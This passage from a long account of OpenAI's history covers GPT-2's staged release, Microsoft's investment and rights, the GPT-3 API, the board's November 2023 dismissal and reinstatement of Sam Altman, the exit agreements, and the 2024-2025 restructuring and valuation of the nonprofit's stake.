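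| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions; larger versions for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A model for detecting GPT-2's text |

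Between the stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI monitored websites and forums for misuse and worked with four research institutions. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's articles. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the machine-written samples. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect the model's output.

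Some of these findings were reasons against release. In August OpenAI wrote that the research on credibility made it more cautious in general, yet it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement. It estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but the one it published in November caught only about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI was reassured in November because readers found the full model only slightly more credible than the next-largest version, scoring it 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse.

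The absence of visible misuse could mean that the model was harmless, that the delay had worked, or that OpenAI was looking in the wrong places. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily observe states or sophisticated criminal groups, and knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI had said that malicious use or a partner's findings might change its plans, but had not specified which result would stop a release. Its partners could therefore supply evidence but could not insist on a delay.

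Other developers had more practical influence over the timing, because withholding a model achieves little once enough other people can build it. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

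In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published a day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported that most academics in the field had reacted negatively. They argued that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. EFF, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised its handling of the release and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that research could progress sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse what they released.

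The announcement attracted publicity, some of it counterproductive. Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, believed that media attention had prompted the online discussions of how to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI was also about to announce that it was taking investors, and a model too dangerous to publish would be a good advertisement to them. But it had no product to protect in February 2019, and it released the full model nine months later, which would be odd if it had wanted to keep a commercial asset to itself. OpenAI may have been motivated by both publicity and concern about misuse.

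OpenAI's motives would have mattered less if the decision-maker had been independent. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model. Testers who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. Staged release also requires a developer to keep the later stages secret. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the model leaked 12 days after the first hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

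### Microsoft's first billion

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI (2019) called "pre-AGI technologies". It also had an option to invest another $1 billion, according to GeekWire. Some of the money would return to Microsoft, because OpenAI would spend it on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

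Kahn (2019) asked Brockman about Microsoft's influence in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*. Brockman said that Microsoft held a "significant but not majority" stake and was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board, but had not taken it. He also stressed that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and would not license one if that went against the mission. OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap.

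Microsoft also had influence that the announcements did not mention. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, "Major Decisions" required the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so none of them could pass without its approval. That percentage implies that the other limited partners together had contributed less than $180 million.

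Four months before the veto, when OpenAI created the partnership, it had said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors received nothing. Since Microsoft could block any merger, the directors could no longer keep that promise on their own. The investors had agreed that the mission came first, but Microsoft owed its duties to its own shareholders, as its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified.

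Under the initial terms, Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) report of Nadella's testimony. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, and its declaration would cut Microsoft off from later models.

On paper, the AGI clause was the board's strongest power over Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, but using it would have been risky. The Charter's definition of AGI leaves plenty of room for dispute, and the board would have been in that dispute with the company that supplied OpenAI's computing. The clause also left Microsoft free to profit from everything OpenAI made before AGI. The 2025 restructuring extended Microsoft's rights beyond AGI.

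### Selling access to GPT-3

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment, it said it would license technology because building a product "would mean changing our focus". Less than eleven months later, on 11 June 2020, it launched a product that Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, described as OpenAI's first step into the corporate world.

OpenAI sold access through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to use another over the internet. Customers sent text to a model run by OpenAI and received text in return. The most powerful model on offer was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Customers never received a copy of the model, so OpenAI could charge them for using it, monitor how they used it and cut off anyone's access.

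OpenAI decided who could use the API and for what. It began with a private test for selected companies and researchers, and reviewed each application before the customer could launch it. Reviewers asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the customer would deal with misuse. OpenAI would end access for uses such as harassment, spam or deliberate deception. Customers were accountable to OpenAI, because they had to explain their applications and could lose the service, but they had no comparable power over OpenAI.

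OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models. The revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Only big companies could afford to run such large models, but smaller ones could use them through an API. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by withdrawing access to the API, which it could not do once a model was published.

In September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it had also given Microsoft an exclusive licence to use GPT-3 in Microsoft's own products. OpenAI kept the right to sell its technology itself, and API customers were unaffected. Musk complained on Twitter that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. According to Michigan Public (2026), he later testified that Altman had reassured him by text that the product would stay open and available to all. At a meeting that October,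 Microsoft executives discussed the perception that Microsoft effectively owned OpenAI, according to notes from the meeting. Musk's criticism had no legal force. He had left the board two years earlier, and Nadella testified that Musk never contacted him to object.

By this point, OpenAI's safety reasons for keeping its models closed had become hard to separate from its commercial ones. Withholding GPT-2 had earned OpenAI no revenue, and it had promised to discuss its strategy publicly again after six months. With GPT-3, concern about misuse and the wish to charge for every use were both reasons to keep the model on OpenAI's own servers and approve each customer. OpenAI promised to broaden access over time, but gave no date or test for publishing the model itself.

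OpenAI had a genuine safety argument for keeping models closed, as well as a commercial one. In a submission to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running their own copies. It also pointed out that it had published other models, such as Whisper, a speech transcription model. But the flagship models it kept closed were both its most capable and its most valuable, so its record does not show whether safety or commercial interest mattered more.

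A better test would be a case where safety and profit conflicted, such as a lucrative customer with a risky application. Outsiders could not see how OpenAI's reviewers handled such cases. Independent researchers could have helped, but they needed OpenAI's permission to study the models. Tens of thousands applied to its academic programme, which started with a very limited number of them. By contrast, anyone could examine GPT-2 after November 2019, including people who wanted to prove OpenAI wrong about it.

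### Whether computing costs left an alternative

OpenAI defends these changes by saying that its mission required far more computing power than donors would pay for. Sutskever testified that the founders came to this view in August 2017, when their system beat an elite video game player and they realised that further progress would "need a big computer". In 2019 OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing, staff and supercomputers over the following years. Kahn noted that its rivals at Google and other large companies often did not have to pay market rates for computing, because their parent companies owned the data centres.

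In 2016 Microsoft agreed to donate $50 million of computing to OpenAI over three years. When OpenAI asked for much more in 2017, a Microsoft executive, Jason Zander, told Nadella that the cost made it "a non-starter" and that he would not "take a complete bath" for publicity. The main difference two years later was that OpenAI had restructured and Microsoft stood to make money. Microsoft invested $1 billion, about seven and a half times everything OpenAI received in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020.

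Critics reply that OpenAI needed billions only because it had chosen to compete to build the most advanced systems. Irpan set out the argument that the world already had enough for-profit AI companies and that OpenAI was valuable because it was not another one. A charity that confined itself to safety research, or to scrutinising other developers, could have survived on donations. OpenAI had rejected that course in its Charter. Whether OpenAI was right to do so depends on how much good a careful developer does by being among the leaders and how much it speeds up the race by joining, rather than on the cost of computing.

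Even if OpenAI had to raise the money, it did not necessarily have to accept these terms. Hood expected Microsoft to gain far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return, which suggests that OpenAI might have obtained a lower cap. It probably had less room to bargain over the licence, since Nadella testified that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. There is also no obvious reason why the public could not have known about the veto.

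OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft grew after 2020. In February 2021, while negotiating another investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The deal closed that March, for up to $2 billion, and neither company disclosed it until January 2023. In 2022 the goal cited most often inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents. Altman had told staff that Microsoft's leaders needed to see that figure to justify their next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion.

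On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. McCauley, who had commented on drafts of the GPT-2 announcement in 2019, and another director, Helen Toner, both testified that they had no advance notice of ChatGPT and learned of it from screenshots on social media. Altman said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology, but he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

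## The OpenAI board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By 22 November it had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. Much of what outsiders know about those days comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost in May 2026.

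### A complaint about honesty

The board had six members, listed in Fan and Nguyen's Harvard law journal article on the episode. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders who held no equity in it. A majority could replace the chief executive without the consent of investors, employees or a court. In testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a nonprofit board's job. He said dismissal is appropriate if the board decides that the chief executive is not advancing the mission.

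Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had been waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened only after several directors had left in quick succession for unrelated reasons.

The outside directors mainly complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, and that she and her colleagues had "real doubts" about what Altman was telling them. Shivon Zilis,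 a director when ChatGPT came out, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about its release without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Part-time directors have few ways of checking a chief executive's account of the company, and if that account is false, they cannot judge his conduct, whatever their legal powers.

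At the request of the three outside directors, Sutskever put together a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to them as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear".

The memo's weakness was that so much of it came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had supplied most or all of the screenshots. One section, on the internal safety board that reviewed models before release, accused Altman of lying to Murati about what the executive Jason Kwon thought of it. Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. The memo suggested several people the directors might interview, but Sutskever did not recall discussing these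 interviews with the directors. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Murati later testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When Musk's lawyer put it to Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had each testified that he lied to or misled them, Altman replied that he did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice.

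The suspicion was mutual. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Her departure would have cut the potential majority against Altman from 4–2 to 3–2.

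### From the vote to the reinstatement

The board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, with neither Altman nor Brockman taking part, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). Altman was in Las Vegas for a motor race. Sutskever told him on a video call that he had lost his job and that an announcement was coming shortly, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an account in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

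In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors gave no example. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day.

Microsoft had invested or committed $13 billion but had no director on OpenAI's board, and it received no advance notice of the dismissal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that a director should have called him first, and that afterwards he could not get a clear explanation from any of them. It was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", he said (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

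Murati also pressed the directors for a fuller justification but could not get a satisfactory one. She testified that Altman had created chaos and at times deceived her, yet she wanted him to stay. When she began working to bring him back, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out without realising that she could determine the outcome herself.

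That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors, especially Toner, were much more supportive. The talks ended almost at once after Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify. A merger would also have needed Microsoft's approval under the 2019 partnership terms.

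On Monday 20 November most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal on Friday, also signed it. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to Altman's return.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

The board's vote removed Altman as chief executive, and no court or regulator overturned it. But OpenAI's value lay largely in its employees, whom the directors could not force to stay, and in computers that Microsoft owned.

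More than 700 of about 770 employees, or over 90%, signed the letter, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg interview with Murati. She was the first to sign. The few dozen employees who had not threatened to resign could not have run a research laboratory or a service with 100 million users.

Many of those employees had a great deal of money at stake. Much of their pay came as units in the for-profit company, which entitled them to a share of its profits but which they could turn into cash only when OpenAI arranged a sale. In November 2023, a group of investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy employees' units at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

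No one can say how many people signed for the money. Some admired Altman, some feared for their work, and some must have found it awkward to refuse when nearly every colleague had signed. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own equity that weekend, although it was later worth about $7 billion (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). But staff had a strong financial incentive to sign and none to refuse. OpenAI's 2019 rules on directors' financial stakes did not address the financial interests of staff, whom the directors needed to carry out their decisions.

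Microsoft then made leaving much safer for employees. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, it had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and large numbers of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. It also publicly offered to match employees' pay. People who threaten to resign together usually have to worry about finding work and whether their colleagues will really go, but having a job waiting for everyone made the threat believable. Nadella said he wanted "to hang on to the band" and keep its members from starting a company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

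Microsoft could make this offer because it already had most of what it needed to carry on OpenAI's work. It owned the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, had a licence to use the technology in its own products, and had some employees working inside OpenAI. Nadella had said in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He explained at the trial that he meant the technology, and that if OpenAI collapsed, "It all just doesn't disappear." If OpenAI's staff had accepted the offer, the directors would have been left with an almost empty company that depended on Microsoft for its computing.

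Other investors also pushed for Altman's return, and Stokel-Walker lists their pressure and the employees' revolt among the reasons he came back. The investors had no vote and had agreed that the mission came before their money. But OpenAI was still losing money and expected to need billions more, and they could refuse to finance the board's next plans.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her reply caused outrage, but it was legally defensible, because a charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose and need not preserve its business at any cost. If a board were never willing to let the company be destroyed, it would have to accept every demand from people able to destroy it.

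Sutskever thought Toner could have been right in some extreme circumstances, but not in these. There was also a practical objection to her position, because most of the researchers would have gone on building advanced AI at Microsoft, under Altman, with no nonprofit board above them and no duty to OpenAI's Charter. A director who distrusted Altman could reasonably conclude that this was worse than having him back. Sutskever said he changed sides as a last desperate attempt, "a Hail Mary", to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

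After Sutskever changed his mind, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still three of the four remaining directors and could legally have refused to reinstate Altman. They gave way, but their legal power gave them some leverage in the negotiations, because only the existing board could reinstate Altman and elect its successors. D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but did not at first rejoin the board, and the new directors were to commission an outside investigation.

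The directors might have done better if they had interviewed the people named in the memo, secured a successor committed to the decision, called Nadella an hour before the announcement and given the staff two or three documented examples. Instead, employees had one sentence about candour to weigh against their own experience of Altman. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way". He thought the process "was rushed" because the board lacked experience.

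The board had reasons for saying little. A detailed accusation could have led to a defamation suit, and much of the evidence would have identified Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge, as its source. A better explanation also might not have been enough. Murati knew the evidence better than almost anyone and still wanted Altman to stay, because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Preparation might have won over some employees, but it would not have given the board its own computers or a buyer for the staff's units.

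McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, saw both the promise and the limits of nonprofit control in the episode. The directors did remove the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups without asking its investors. Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, are more critical and argue that the directors hurt investors and also damaged their own mission (reported in Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*).

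### The new board and the law firm's review

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined him and D'Angelo on the board. Microsoft had learned of the dismissal when everybody else did. It now received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

Microsoft also had some say over who else might join the board. Altman and others at OpenAI asked Nadella for his views on possible directors. GeekWire reported from the trial that he objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella pointed out that the board was free to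 ignore him. Even so, Altman, whom the board had just dismissed, was discussing with OpenAI's largest investor who should supervise him in future.

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. It also found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or the company's statements to investors and customers.

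According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the former directors had acted within their "broad discretion", had accurately described their decision and reasons in their public statement, and had not foreseen the turmoil. It also found that they had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The findings on discretion and removal are consistent, since a board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive it is not obliged to dismiss.

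OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish the report itself. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) quoted the finding about trust, but the summary did not explain what had destroyed that trust. Altman might have repeatedly misled the directors, which would make the breakdown his fault, or they might have believed secondhand stories without checking them, which would make a good part of it theirs. Because the wording fits either case, readers outside OpenAI could not judge whether the new board was right to express "full confidence" in him.

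The committee was also in an awkward position, because Taylor and Summers had their seats only as a result of the old board reversing its decision, and they were now overseeing an inquiry into whether that decision had been sound. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence. Companies often keep such reports confidential to protect witnesses and preserve legal privilege, but a charity whose beneficiary is humanity could have published a fuller account with names and private details removed.

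The old board had not claimed to be stopping a dangerous model, and in that narrow sense Toner and McCauley's testimony is consistent with the finding that safety was not the cause of the dismissal. Their complaint was still relevant to safety, because directors who cannot believe what they are told about safety reviews cannot oversee them. Sutskever made this connection explicit in his memo, where he accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive" to developing safe AGI.

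Toner and McCauley had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to their joint statement in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024). Two months later they argued in The Economist that AI companies could not govern themselves and needed outside regulation, as Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) also reported. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept the former directors' claims about OpenAI, and cited the review. The 2026 testimony strengthened the former directors' case, because Murati and Sutskever, two of OpenAI's most senior executives at the time of the dismissal, described similar behaviour under oath. It does not show that dismissal was the right remedy, and Murati thought it was not.

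Along with the summary, OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin the board with three new outside directors. It also adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

### The exit agreements

While it was setting up the hotline, OpenAI was still asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the practice in May 2024, days after Sutskever and other prominent safety researchers had left. The agreements also barred former employees from disclosing that the restriction existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, risked losing units they had already earned.

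Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI governance, was one of the few who refused to sign. He left in April 2024 believing that he was giving up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, and by saying so he helped expose the agreements. OpenAI could also put pressure on former employees by excluding them from future sales of units. Because the units had no public market, they were worth very little to an owner who could not take part in those sales.

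Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that included the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but he was responsible for them. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

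The agreements make it hard to interpret the silence of OpenAI's former staff. A former employee who said nothing before May 2024 may have had no complaints, or may have stayed quiet to avoid losing a large sum of money. Investors, regulators and the nonprofit's directors could not tell which was true.

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated the board by acting together. Their chief executive was on their side, they had jobs waiting at Microsoft, and their equity was at risk if they did nothing. A researcher who thinks a release is unsafe usually objects alone, against the chief executive's wishes and with no job waiting elsewhere, and may put their equity at risk by speaking. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the company dissolved her team in 2024. It let the members look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her continue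 the work, so she left.

Withdrawing the exit agreements removed one penalty for speaking out, but employees could still lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety (AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). They said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

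## The dispute over OpenAI's conversion and the conditions set by two states, 2024 to 2025

On 27 December 2024, thirteen months after Sam Altman's reinstatement, OpenAI published a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Ten months later the business became a public benefit corporation (PBC) as planned, but the nonprofit kept the power to choose the PBC's directors. In the meantime OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent and had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have sued to stop the change.

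### What the investors wanted

OpenAI (2024) said that in 2019 it had expected to need around $10 billion to build AGI, but now needed far more. It wrote that investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares without unusual terms. OpenAI also complained that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

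In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, titled *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company's structure had led many potential investors to decline, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. Obsolete estimated that OpenAI might have had to return $26.6 billion to investors.

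Losing that much money would have been serious, but OpenAI had accepted the investors' conditions itself. Luigi Zingales, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school, doubted that the structure was a real obstacle, because a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits fundraising. His argument works for the first investors, but Microsoft's cap was only about seven times its investment, a return that a very successful company could produce.

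In May 2025 OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control but remove the caps on investors' profits. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, then reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reported. Investors seem to have been willing to accept the nonprofit's control if their profits were not capped.

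### What the December plan would have taken away

Under the December plan, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, valued by independent financial advisers, and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder.

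The plan would also have weakened oversight by the attorneys general. They supervise charities, and had authority over OpenAI's business only because a charity controlled it. After the change, they could have examined the nonprofit's grants, but only stockholders could have sued if the PBC ignored its mission.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, warned of "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a rich nonprofit doing good works elsewhere would make it easier for the PBC to become a "normal company".

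### The legal case against it

The directors of a charity can change how it pursues its purpose, but they may not abandon the purpose. In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers argued that OpenAI's conversion plan would abandon the nonprofit's purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* pointed out that this legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is different from building it. The signatories argued that control over AGI's development was so important to this purpose that the directors would breach their fiduciary duty by giving it up. They also argued that the plan was contrary to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, an objection that would apply however carefully the directors had studied the plan.

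OpenAI's past statements could have helped the opponents in court. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, noted that courts in both states may consider outside evidence when they interpret a certificate. In 2019, for example, Greg Brockman said OpenAI's goal was not to be the one to build AGI but to make sure it went well for the world.

A separate coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general on 9 April. It argued that OpenAI held all its assets in charitable trust and had failed to protect them. The coalition wanted the state to stop the restructuring, have the assets properly valued and give them to charities independent of OpenAI. The campaign group Public Citizen also wanted the nonprofit dissolved.

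OpenAI replied that the charity's assets were mainly its financial interests in the for-profit company. It said the charity had acquired these at a fair price in 2019, based on an independent valuation, and that they had never left charitable use. Its lawyers compared OpenAI to Mozilla, a nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser. This was a reasonable answer to the complaint about property but not to the complaint about control, which OpenAI no longer had to answer by the time it sent the letter on 15 May.

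### The reversal in May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Bret Taylor, the board chairman, wrote that the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice credited the change to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general. They had considerable bargaining power because even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring past the investors' deadlines.

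OpenAI's managers may also have seen an advantage in keeping the nonprofit. In February 2025, soon after Elon Musk offered to buy it, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit's board special voting rights as a defence against a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites this report and warns that such rights can protect directors from large stockholders without advancing the mission.

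Taylor called the new arrangement "extremely close" to the old one. The critics disagreed, because the directors of a PBC ordinarily balance its mission against profit, whereas OpenAI's existing company had to put the mission first. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee and one of the organisers of the open letter, told Frazier that the announcement had "little impact" on their concerns. In the negotiations that followed, the attorneys general obtained the rule on safety decisions described below. In September they wrote to OpenAI about deaths connected with ChatGPT. They stated that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this requirement.

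### What the nonprofit's rights were worth

OpenAI had to put a price on the nonprofit's rights to exchange them for shares. The nonprofit had a small capped stake, which Reuters had put at about 2% in 2023, and a right to all profits above the investors' caps. It also controlled the company. Buyers usually pay more per share for a stake that gives them control, and the difference is called a control premium.

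On 10 February 2025 a group led by Musk, including xAI and several investment firms, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, which gave one indication of what its control of OpenAI was worth. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the charity should receive fair compensation for losing control of "the most transformative technology of our time". He had written to both states in January about competitive bidding, according to Value the Markets' *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*. OpenAI's board rejected the offer within the week.

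Musk's bid was more than three times the $30 billion stake the nonprofit was then reportedly set to receive. It equalled 62% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might raise its next round at a valuation of $300 billion, about three times the bid.

Musk's $97.4 billion bid is not a reliable measure of the market price, because he owned a competitor and might have paid extra to take over or disrupt a rival. His lawyers also said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI called the offer a sham and argued that it was irrelevant because control was not changing hands. That is correct about control, since a charity that keeps control should not also be paid for it. But the nonprofit was still giving up its claim to profits above the caps, and Musk's single price for everything does not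 show what that claim was worth.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that investors could receive at most about $272 billion under the caps. The table uses that figure to compare the old arrangement with the 26% of the shares that the nonprofit eventually received, on the assumption that the nonprofit would have received everything above $272 billion and nothing below it.

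| Total eventually paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,728 billion | $1,300 billion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit is better off with the shares as long as OpenAI pays out less than about $368 billion in total. The real threshold was probably higher, because OpenAI had raised more money since Levine's estimate and Microsoft's cap was due to grow every year.

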